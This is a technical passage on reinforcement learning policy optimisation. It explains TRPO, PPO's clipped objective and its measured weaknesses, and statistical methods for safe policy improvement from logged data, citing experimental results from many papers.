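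In the two-action policy from the first section, F is p(1 − p). At x = 0, F is 0.25, and a KL limit of 0.01 allows x to move by 0.28. At x = 5, F is about 0.0066, and the same limit allows a move of 1.73, because the policy barely responds to x there. But the approximation is rough over that distance. Moving from 5 to 3.27 gives an actual KL divergence of 0.019, almost twice the limit, so the line search would shorten the step. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. However, the search uses the same batch as the gradient, so it cannot detect a misleading batch.

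### The natural gradient

The direction d is older than TRPO. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, pointed out that the ordinary gradient depends on how the programmer parameterizes the policy. Rescaling one parameter by a factor of ten changes the direction of the step, even though the available policies stay the same. Measuring distance with F, which depends on the action probabilities, largely removes this problem.

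In the two-state problem from the previous section, the agent almost stops visiting the better state. The natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner than the ordinary gradient on this problem because it evened out the learning between the two states. But the calculation used exact gradients, and an agent learning from samples would still have to visit the neglected state to learn about it.

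In Tetris, greedy policy iteration improved quickly and then got drastically worse. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly and did not degrade. Kakade also remarked that adding a line search would guarantee improvement. TRPO later used a similar search as its last step, though it checks the predicted return rather than the true return.

The natural gradient method that Schulman and colleagues used for comparison multiplies d by a fixed step size. The KL divergence of its updates therefore varies with the gradient, roughly quadrupling when the gradient doubles. TRPO recalculates the length of every step to keep the KL divergence near δ.

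### Swimming, hopping and walking

Schulman and colleagues tested the algorithm on three two-dimensional robots in a physics simulator. The policies were small neural networks, with 364 parameters for the swimmer, 4,806 for the hopper and 8,206 for the walker. All three robots earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and the hopper and walker also earned a bonus for staying upright. They set the limit δ to 0.01 throughout and ran each algorithm five times per task.

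TRPO learned all three gaits. The natural gradient with a fixed step size did well on the swimmer and on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Schulman and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for it, each three times the last, and kept the best. They could test the limit on the largest KL divergence only on the cart-pole task, where learning was somewhat slower than with the limit on the average. They took this as evidence that the two limits have a similar effect, but a result from a six-parameter policy on an easy task is weak evidence about rare states in a large problem.

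A later benchmark helps identify which part of TRPO accounts for its performance. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) included a natural gradient method that scales each step to a chosen KL divergence but has no line search. The table gives the average return over all of training, across five runs.

| Robot | Ordinary policy gradient | Natural gradient with scaled steps | TRPO |
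|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Hopper | 714 | 1,155 | 1,183 |
| Walker | 507 | 1,383 | 1,194 |

With scaled steps, the natural gradient did about as well as TRPO, so its fixed step size in 2015 probably explains its failure then. The line search still helped somewhat. On the swimmer, TRPO's best limit was 0.1, while the method without a search needed smaller steps to avoid collapses and did best at 0.05. The larger limit made learning slightly faster.

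The trust region does not control what kind of behaviour the agent learns. Schulman and colleagues had to penalise the walker for hard foot impacts to get a smooth walk instead of a hop. A fall ended the hopper's episode, but the update did not limit how often it fell during training. Constrained policy optimization later added limits of that kind.

The results on seven Atari games were mixed. Schulman and colleagues tested two ways of collecting data. One follows ordinary play. The other, called vine, returns the simulator to selected states and tries several actions from each. At least one version beat deep Q-learning on four games, but on Breakout the better version scored 34 and deep Q-learning scored 168. Neither version scored higher on any game than a method that combined tree search with supervised learning. On Q*bert, vine scored 7,733 and ordinary play 1,974, possibly because vine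 tried actions evenly and so explored more. Each score comes from a single run, and Schulman and colleagues warn that results varied substantially between runs.

### Does the update do what the theory promises?

The theorem guarantees steady improvement when the advantages are known exactly and the full penalty for changing the policy is applied. TRPO meets neither condition, and Schulman and colleagues say only that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". Later measurements show which parts of the guarantee hold in practice.

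Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that TRPO kept the average KL divergence between successive policies within its limit on a simulated humanoid. The predicted gain is less dependable. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that late in training, steps that raised the predicted gain often lowered the true return. They used 2,048 interactions per update, a typical number by then, and gradient estimates from so little data correlated poorly with the true gradient. When they used far more data, TRPO's predictions matched the true return much more closely. This suggests that the mismatch comes mainly from sampling error, which the theory leaves out.

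The 2015 experiments used 50,000 interactions per update for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and walker. Ilyas and colleagues used far less data and tuned δ to between 0.04 and 0.13, well above the original 0.01. The steady progress in the original experiments may therefore be due as much to the amount of data as to the KL limit.

Five runs are also too few to show how reliable the algorithm is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran TRPO ten times on a simulated half-cheetah, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size reached average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

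### The cost in fresh data

TRPO takes one step per batch and then discards the data. In the original experiments, the hopper and walker each trained for 200 updates, or 200 million interactions. A real robot acting 100 times a second would need about 23 days of continuous operation to collect that much data, not counting time spent picking it up after falls. The vine sampling method gives more accurate advantage estimates, but it requires even more calls to the simulator and is rarely possible outside one.

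Methods that reuse old data can learn faster but less steadily. Henderson and colleagues compared TRPO with one such method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), on four simulated robots. On the half-cheetah, DDPG reached an average return of 5,037 and TRPO reached 1,255. But the 95% confidence interval for DDPG ran from 3,664 to 6,574, about six times as wide as TRPO's. On the hopper and the walker, TRPO had a higher average and a narrower interval than DDPG. Duan and colleagues also found that DDPG learned faster on some tasks but that its performance could fall sharply during training.

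More data may not help when the agent has to find a distant reward. Duan and colleagues put the swimmer and a four-legged robot in mazes and rewarded them only for reaching the goal. After 500 updates, TRPO's average return was zero in both mazes. The methods without a KL limit also scored zero, so the limit was not the only obstacle.

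## Proximal policy optimization and what clipping does

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy many times on each batch of data, where TRPO updates it once, and avoids TRPO's matrix calculations. PPO replaces TRPO's constraint on the KL divergence with clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Later measurements showed that clipping restrains the policy but does not reliably keep it inside a trust region.

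### Several steps from one batch

A PPO agent collects a batch of interactions, estimates the advantages once, and then goes over the batch several times, taking a gradient step on each small random portion. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), for example, used batches of 4,096 interactions, portions of 128 and ten passes, which makes 320 gradient steps per batch. The basic policy gradient method would take only one step on the same data.

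After the first step, the data come from an older policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio,

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

and the predicted gain becomes the average of r·Â over the batch. The ratio corrects for different actions but not for different states, so, as in TRPO, the prediction is reliable only near the old policy.

Maximizing r·Â alone for many steps can ruin a policy. The batch average of r·Â keeps rising as long as the agent shifts probability towards actions with positive estimated advantages, however rough those estimates are. Suppose the old policy took some action with probability 0.01, and the action appears once in the batch, with a high return due to luck. One small step makes the action slightly more likely, but hundreds could push its probability close to 1. The ratio r would then be close to 100, giving the lucky sample almost a hundred times its original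 weight.

### The clipped objective

PPO instead maximises the average of

min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer end of it. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows what happens to a single sample outside that range.

| Advantage Â | Ratio r | r·Â | Clipped r times Â | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
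|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | raises r |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | lowers r |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the policy has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. If a good action is already 50% more likely than before, its sample no longer pushes the probability higher. The gradient remains if the policy has moved the wrong way, so when steps taken for other samples have halved a good action's probability, its own sample still pushes that probability back up.

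This requires taking the smaller value. With the clipped term alone, the gradient would be zero in all four cases, and a good action that had become too rare would stay rare. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried the clipped term alone in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

Clipping never pulls the ratio back once the policy has moved too far in the favoured direction. It also has no effect on the first gradient step on each batch, because every ratio equals 1 at that point. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this step can therefore move the policy any distance, depending on the learning rate.

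### A penalty that adjusts itself

Schulman and colleagues also tested a penalty on the KL divergence. The agent maximises the average of r·Â − β·KL(old‖new) and measures the divergence after each update. It halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, β changes when the divergence is below about 0.0067 or above 0.015.

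Adjusting the penalty coefficient β after each update avoids having to choose one value for a whole training run, a difficulty that had led TRPO to use a constraint instead. But the new β applies only to the next update, so the agent keeps any update that overshot the target KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues report that updates far from the target did occur, but rarely.

### The 2017 experiments

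Schulman and colleagues compared these restraints on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds and one million interactions per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs for each setting.

| Restraint | Settings | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, target | 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
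| Fixed KL penalty, β | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Without restraint, the average score was negative because the policy for the half-cheetah task ended up much worse than a random one. This is strong evidence that an agent taking many gradient steps per batch needs some restraint, at least at this learning rate. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipping setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12. Schulman and colleagues also chose the best settings on the same tasks they report.

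PPO with ε = 0.2 did better than TRPO and several other methods on almost all the robot tasks. It trained on a million interactions in total, as many as TRPO had used for a single policy update on the hopper task in 2015.

Schulman and colleagues compared PPO on 49 Atari games with A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, and ACER, which also learns from stored experience. They ran each method three times per game. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER had the highest average in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in one, with one tie. So PPO tended to learn faster, while ACER more often finished ahead. These counts do not show how large the differences were or how steadily either method improved.

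PPO still needs far more data than methods that reuse old experience, such as SAC. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PPO took about 7.2 million interactions to reach a return of 5,000 on a simulated humanoid, while SAC took about 343,000. But PPO used less computing time, running 20 million interactions in about 2 hours, compared with about 72 hours for SAC. PPO is therefore much more attractive in a fast simulator than on a real robot.

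### How much of the success is due to clipping

The standard PPO program contains much more than the clipped objective. Engstrom and colleagues identified nine additions that the 2017 paper barely describes or omits, including scaling the rewards, normalising the observations, initialising the network's weights in a particular way and gradually lowering the learning rate. They tested PPO and TRPO with and without such additions, training at least 80 agents for each figure below.

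| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions improved both methods on every task, usually by more than the difference between PPO and TRPO. With them, TRPO beat PPO on the humanoid task. The 2017 comparison therefore partly measured the quality of the code.

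Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. Their results support this on the hopper and the humanoid, where the confidence intervals with and without clipping overlap. On the walker, removing clipping lowered the return by 425, and the intervals do not overlap.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they removed clipping, or widened the range to ε = 0.6, performance fluctuated dramatically and the agents failed on all their robot tasks. The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the version without clipping separately, and its policy learning rates were 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's, whereas every variant in the 2017 ablation used the same learning rate. It seems that small steps can do much of what clipping does, and that clipping lets engineers take larger steps without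 ruining the policy.

### Ratios outside the range

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy. On the humanoid, the largest ratio in a batch consistently exceeded the limit of 1 + ε, with and without the additions, but the average KL divergence stayed comparable to TRPO's limit of 0.07. The agents had well-tuned settings, so this result does not show that clipping would keep the average low at other learning rates.

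Wang and colleagues found maximum probability ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, though the clipping limit was 1.2. On the hopper, the walker and a simple reaching task, more than 30% of all ratios ended outside the clipping range.

This happens because all the samples share one network. Once a sample's ratio leaves the range in the favoured direction, its gradient becomes zero, but updates for other samples still change the network and can push the ratio further out. Wang and colleagues proved that a small step does this whenever the overall gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient the sample would have had without clipping. In a million samples, they found this condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum worsen the problem because they keep moving partly in the direction of earlier gradients.

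Clipping is meant to make heavy reuse of data safe. However, *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) found that PPO consistently broke the ratio limit with ten passes per batch, though it respected the limit with one. An ordinary policy gradient method without clipping also stayed within the limit.

A ratio inside the clipping range does not guarantee a small KL divergence, because PPO computes the ratio only for the action the agent took. Suppose a policy has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent takes the first. An update that changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 leaves the ratio at exactly 1, but the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about 1.8. As the last probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit.

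In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) regard this as an extreme case because it concerns a single sample. Averaged over the old policy's possible actions, the ratio's distance from 1 is exactly twice the total variation between the old and new policies. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the average total variation would be at most 0.1, the same ceiling that TRPO's theory gives for a KL divergence of 0.01. The clipping range is therefore a sensible trust region, but clipping does not reliably keep the ratios within it.

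For this reason, the guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to track the approximate KL divergence even when they use clipping. Many implementations also stop training on a batch early or lower the learning rate when the policy moves too far.

### The cost to exploration

Limiting the probability ratio restricts rare actions the most. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.5 to beyond 0.6, or from 0.01 to beyond 0.012. In a policy with two actions, a KL limit of 0.01 would allow increases to about 0.57 and 0.031, which is slightly tighter than clipping for the common action and much looser for the rare one.

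If every update stopped at the limit, an action would need 22 updates to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, and the agent would have to sample it and estimate a positive advantage for it each time. Actions that are already common can gain probability quickly. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed that PPO tends to keep lowering the probability of actions that are already unlikely under the current policy. An agent that starts with a bad policy can therefore get stuck with it. The paper proposed a wider clipping range for these unlikely actions. Clipping also slows increases in the probability of rare words, which matters when engineers train language models to reason.

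Wang and colleagues tested a version of PPO that clips when the KL divergence in a state passes a limit. Its policies kept noticeably higher entropy than standard PPO on all tasks, which suggests that they explored more, and it learned faster on almost all of them. The full method, Truly PPO, also penalises divergence beyond the limit, which pulls the policy back towards the old one. Over ten runs, its average return was 4,085 on the walker and 3,264 on the hopper, compared with 3,276 and 2,849 for PPO. It reached a return of 3,000 with 46% fewer interactions than PPO on the walker and 38% fewer on the hopper. On the swimmer, its average return was slightly below PPO's.

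### Collapse in long training runs

The 2017 robot comparison stopped after a million interactions, too early to reveal some failures. In 2023, Dohare and colleagues reported that PPO's performance can collapse if training continues longer. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reproduced the decline on several simulated robots, though it shows results only for the tasks where PPO collapsed. The approximate KL divergence of the updates increased over training despite the clipped objective. Keeping the network's weights within fixed bounds limited the divergence, and performance continued to improve.

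One suspected cause is Adam, the optimiser that PPO programs normally use. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. In reinforcement learning, gradients often stay tiny for a long time and then become large. When this happens, the first average catches up long before the second, and the steps can briefly grow to about 6.5 times the learning rate.

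Using the same setting for both averages removes this surge, but it may not be enough to keep training stable. *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO agent that averaged 800 points after 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. With both settings at 0.99, the agent passed 700 points in under 100,000 steps but soon collapsed. This was a small project on a single game, without further tuning.

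Moalla and colleagues traced the collapses described in the first section to the network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. They measured how many independent dimensions captured 99% of the variation in these features across states. They used the original PPO's network designs and settings, with five seeds per configuration, but did not lower the learning rate during training. The number of dimensions eventually fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot configurations. More passes over each batch sped up the decline, while fewer passes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

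In the collapsed agents, most neurons in that layer had stopped responding to the input. The policy's output then depended almost entirely on constants in the final layer, which is why these agents acted almost at random in every state. The value network was often still in good condition when the policy collapsed, so better value estimates alone would not have prevented the collapse.

Clipping becomes less effective as the network's features deteriorate. When the network represents many states similarly, an update for one sample changes the action probabilities in all of them, including those where clipping has removed the gradient. The policy then moves further, which damages the features more. Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons. This mitigated the collapse and kept the ratios under better control, which supports their explanation.

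### Alternatives to the clip

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, replaces clipping with a smooth penalty. The agent maximises the average of

r·Â − |Â|·(r − 1)² / (2ε).

For an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2, this objective is highest at r = 1.2. At r = 1.5, where PPO's gradient is zero, its slope is −1.5, so the sample's gradient pushes the ratio back towards the range. Every sample outside the range now has a gradient that pushes its ratio back.

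Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six simulated robot tasks with five seeds, using policy networks of three and seven layers. They recorded the highest batch average of |r − 1| during training. With three layers, each method had the higher return on three tasks. PPO's value for this deviation was at most 0.23 on four tasks but above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it was above 100 on every task, and PPO's returns fell on all six, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003. SPO's deviation never exceeded 0.2 at either depth, and its returns improved on five of the six tasks with the deeper network.

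The true average of |r − 1| cannot exceed 2, so batch averages in the thousands must come from sampled actions whose probability had risen enormously. SPO clearly controls the ratio better. Its advantage in return is less certain, because Xie and colleagues did not retune the other settings for the deeper network, and PPO might have performed well with a lower learning rate. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the same penalty to language models.

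*Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) defines the trust region by how much the two policies overlap, measured as the sum of √(π_old·π_new) over all actions. This sum is 1 for identical policies and 0 for policies with no action in common. The paper's version of PPO, BPPO, replaces r with √r throughout the clipped objective. This reduces the influence of extreme ratios, since a ratio of 100 becomes 10. With ε = 0.2, the range for r becomes 0.64 to 1.44, wider than PPO's.

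The BPPO experiments used nine seeds on six robot tasks and averaged the middle half of the results for each task. BPPO scored best on five of the six, and its overall mean was 1,878, compared with 1,405 for PPO. On a second set of five control tasks, BPPO and PPO scored about the same, at 396.1 and 395.8. On four procedurally generated games, with three seeds, BPPO beat PPO on two and tied on two, but TRPO had the best score on two of the four.

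The gain on the first set may partly reflect a weak baseline. PPO scored only 148 on the humanoid in runs of 10 million interactions, although Wang and colleagues' PPO agents had passed 5,000 in fewer interactions on an earlier version of the task. BPPO also still clips. Its gradient vanishes outside the range, so other samples can push a ratio further out, as they do in PPO.

Trivedi and colleagues noticed a different problem in their PPO runs on the humanoid. The ratios shrank over training and learning levelled off early, apparently because the updates had become too small to be useful. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) attribute some such plateaus to the batch objective becoming a poor estimate of the true one as training goes on, so that the agent can improve its score on the batch without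 getting better at the task. Ilyas and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch late in PPO training, and it persisted even with far larger batches, unlike in TRPO. Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to collect experience from up to a million copies of the environment at once, which is practical only in a very fast simulator.

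## Updates that must pass a statistical test on logged data

TRPO and PPO make no allowance for errors in their advantage estimates, so even a small update can lower the return, and the drop appears only when the new policy is run. A company that chooses advertisements for its customers, or a hospital with an established treatment protocol, may want evidence before it changes policies. It already has a policy that works reasonably well and a log of what happened under that policy. It can use the log to test whether a proposed policy is probably no worse, and keep the old one if the test doesn't show this.

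The check matters most when mistakes take a long time to correct. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) gives the examples of software on many separate devices, which engineers cannot patch quickly, and crop management and clinical tests, where results may take years to appear.

### Estimating a return without running the policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy from episodes that another policy produced. The standard method, importance weighting, multiplies the return of each logged episode by

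w = product over all steps t of π_new(a_t|s_t) / π_old(a_t|s_t).

An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one therefore counts double. Unlike PPO's one-step ratio, the full product also corrects for the different states the new policy reaches. The average weighted return is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, as long as the old policy has some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

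The drawback is that the weights can become very large. If the new policy is 20% more likely than the old one to take each action in a 20-step episode, the weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. A few such episodes can dominate the average, so the company also needs to know how far off the estimate could be. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for n independent values between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean is no lower than

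sample mean − b·√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Keeping the error within ε therefore requires n = b²·ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) episodes. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that is about 600 episodes if returns are unweighted and lie between 0 and 1. If weighted returns can reach 10, it is about 60,000, because the number of episodes grows with the square of the range.

The range of weighted returns can be far wider in practice. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) collected 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. With that range, Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 10²⁰ episodes for an error of 0.05. With the 100,000 available, it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000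 on the new policy's return, which had to lie between 0 and 1.

Their remedy is to cap every weighted return X at some value c. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. The new bound is

average of min(X, c) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V·ln(2/δ) / n ),

where V is the sample variance of the capped values. The enormous range b has disappeared, and the cap that replaces it is divided by n instead of √n. A low cap discards too much of the return and a high one widens the margin, so the method chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest. For Mountain Car the best cap was around 100, and the bound was 0.154, not far below the average weighted return of 0.191.

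Thomas and colleagues then tested the bound on advertising, using a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. Each user saw 20 advertisements. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user, and a new policy averaged 0.086, about 12% more. It took data from 2 million logged users to establish with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its average was still only 0.077. With 5 million users, the lower bound rose to 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, but few hospitals could collect data on this scale.

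### Propose, test, deploy

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built a complete update procedure around this bound. The user chooses a performance floor, normally the old policy's estimated return, and an acceptable error rate δ.

1. The algorithm puts a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches the training set for the policy with the highest predicted return among those it expects to pass the test.
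3. It computes a lower bound on that policy's return from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the floor, it returns the new policy. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in service.

The split matters because a search over many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two bad policies with an error rate of 5% each, the chance of accepting at least one could be 10%, and a realistic search covers far more than two. Testing a single candidate on data not used to choose it keeps the error rate at δ.

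The capped bound is conservative, so Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximations. One is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The other is the statistical bootstrap, which recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. These approximations need less data but don't strictly guarantee the error rate.

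On Mountain Car, the version using the capped bound never accepted a change with 50 episodes of data, but it accepted improvements with 900. With 5,000, all three versions found an optimal policy. Restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, as in conservative policy iteration, let the capped version accept improvements with 400 episodes instead of 900, because it limited overfitting to the small training set. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy, the bootstrap version found improvements from as few as 50 episodes. Thomas and colleagues also ran conservative policy iteration on a small gridworld for comparison, and it made no changes in the 1,400 episodes they plotted.

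They also simulated advertising again, with data from a different company. Here even the capped bound accepted improvements within about 3,000 episodes, compared with 2 million in the earlier study. One likely reason is that the algorithm now searched for policies that would pass the test, whereas a separate learning program produced the earlier candidate. The observed error rates were zero on the gridworld and the advertising task and below 0.6% on Mountain Car, against a permitted 5%. The advertising figure comes from only ten trials, too few to estimate the rate of rare errors reliably.

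The guarantee covers one update at a time. The original paper gave a limit of 2δ on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 updates at δ = 0.05. Keeping the total risk over 20 updates at 5% would require testing each at δ = 0.0025, which doubles the data in the Hoeffding example from 600 to 1,200 episodes per update. The repeated version in the experiments also reused old test data, so its guarantee is only approximate after the first change. Its floor stayed at the original policy's return, so a later update could lose part of an earlier gain and still pass.

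These tests assume that the environment will behave as it did when the data was logged. Advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because users' behaviour changes, and a bound computed from last month's data may not hold this month.

Berducci and Grosu used the t-test version during online training on a cart-pole task, applying it to safety costs instead of reward. An ordinary policy gradient method with a well-chosen learning rate learned faster than the tested updates. At ten times that learning rate, its costs fluctuated wildly, while the tested updates kept improving the policy. When a batch was too small to show that an update was acceptable, the algorithm left the policy unchanged.

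### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

The test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so one badly supported change can sink a proposal that is good everywhere else. Laroche and colleagues decide separately for each action in each state. Their method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), counts how often each pair of state and action occurs in the log. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the old policy's probability. The remaining probability goes to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the old policy and has nothing to do with resampling.)

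The table shows the rule in an invented state with four actions and a threshold of 10.

| Action | Old probability | Times in log | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0 |

An ordinary learner would switch entirely to C based on four results. SPIBB keeps C's probability at 0.1 and moves the rest to B. The new policy therefore keeps trying C, and if C is better, a later update can adopt it once the count reaches 10. The old policy never takes action D, so D never appears in the log, and the rule copies its probability of zero into every later policy, even if D is the best action. Importance weighting has the same limitation, because its estimate of a new policy's return leaves out what the policy would earn from actions missing from the log.

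Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the old one's, where

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N)·ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − estimated gain.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V_max is the largest possible return. The guarantee is very weak at practical thresholds. The SPIBB paper's gridworld has 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and returns of at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and N = 20, a threshold from some of the paper's experiments, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at usable settings therefore comes from its experiments.

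Laroche and colleagues tested the small problems unusually thoroughly. For each setting, they generated 100,000 random logs, trained a policy on each and averaged the worst 1% of results. On the gridworld, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary learning from the log improved the average but fairly often produced terrible policies, sometimes even with very large logs. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice, and the learner treated lucky outcomes as typical. A variant of SPIBB, which can lower the probability of an action with little data but never raise it, stayed above the old policy's score even in the worst 1%. This variant has no formal guarantee, and over repeated updates it can eliminate a rare action before the agent has tried it enough.

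The quality of the old policy determines whether this caution is worthwhile. Laroche and colleagues compared old policies ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal on random problems with 50 states. Only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of cases when the old policy was nearly optimal. When it was poor, ordinary learning was better on average and also safer, while SPIBB kept reproducing the old policy's bad behaviour until the logs were large.

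Exact counts are useless for a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, so the researchers counted similar states together. They trained deep Q-networks on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, repeating each setting 300 times. The networks did much worse than the old policy without SPIBB but outperformed it on average with SPIBB. At thresholds of 8 or more, they also outperformed it in the worst 10% of runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) later relaxed the strict copying rule and reported gains in safety and average performance.

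### Staying where a learned model is accurate

An agent that learns from game screens rarely sees the same state twice, so it cannot count visits in this way. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to agents that learn online with a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward. Such a model is reliable only where the agent has been. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a large reward in a region the agent almost never enters. The mistake barely affects the model's average accuracy, but an agent that plans with the model will head for that region.

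Deep SPI's theory prevents this by keeping every probability ratio close to 1, so that the new policy mostly visits familiar states. The true gain from an update is then at least the gain the model predicts, minus an allowance for the model's errors. The allowance is proportional to the average episode length, the model's average error per step and

1/(1/r − γ) + 1/(1 − γ),

where r is the largest probability ratio. The theorem requires r to be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, an update may therefore raise an action's probability by only about 1%, where PPO's usual clipping range extends to 20%. At that pace, an action needs about 390 updates to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, instead of 22.

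Even then, the guarantee can be empty. With r = 1.005, episodes of 1,000 steps and an average reward error of only 0.001, the allowance is about 300, but if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no update can change the discounted return by more than 200.

The practical algorithm, Deep SPI, uses PPO's clipped objective instead of enforcing the limit. It subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantage, so that clipping also restrains changes made to improve the model. In a small maze with two similar-looking corridors, one move brought a large reward in one corridor and a large penalty in the other. PPO's network represented the two decision points identically and reached a return of about 4.8, while Deep SPI's network distinguished them and reached about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, Deep SPI had better overall scores than both PPO and a version of PPO with the same model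 training but no restraint on it. These final scores do not show whether individual updates ever lowered the return.

### The price of a performance floor

A method that learns only from logs depends on the exploration the old policy did. If the agent may experiment, researchers ask how much it can explore without its performance falling below a set minimum. They have answered this most fully for bandits, which are single-state problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions. They measure lost reward as regret, the shortfall compared with always taking the best action.

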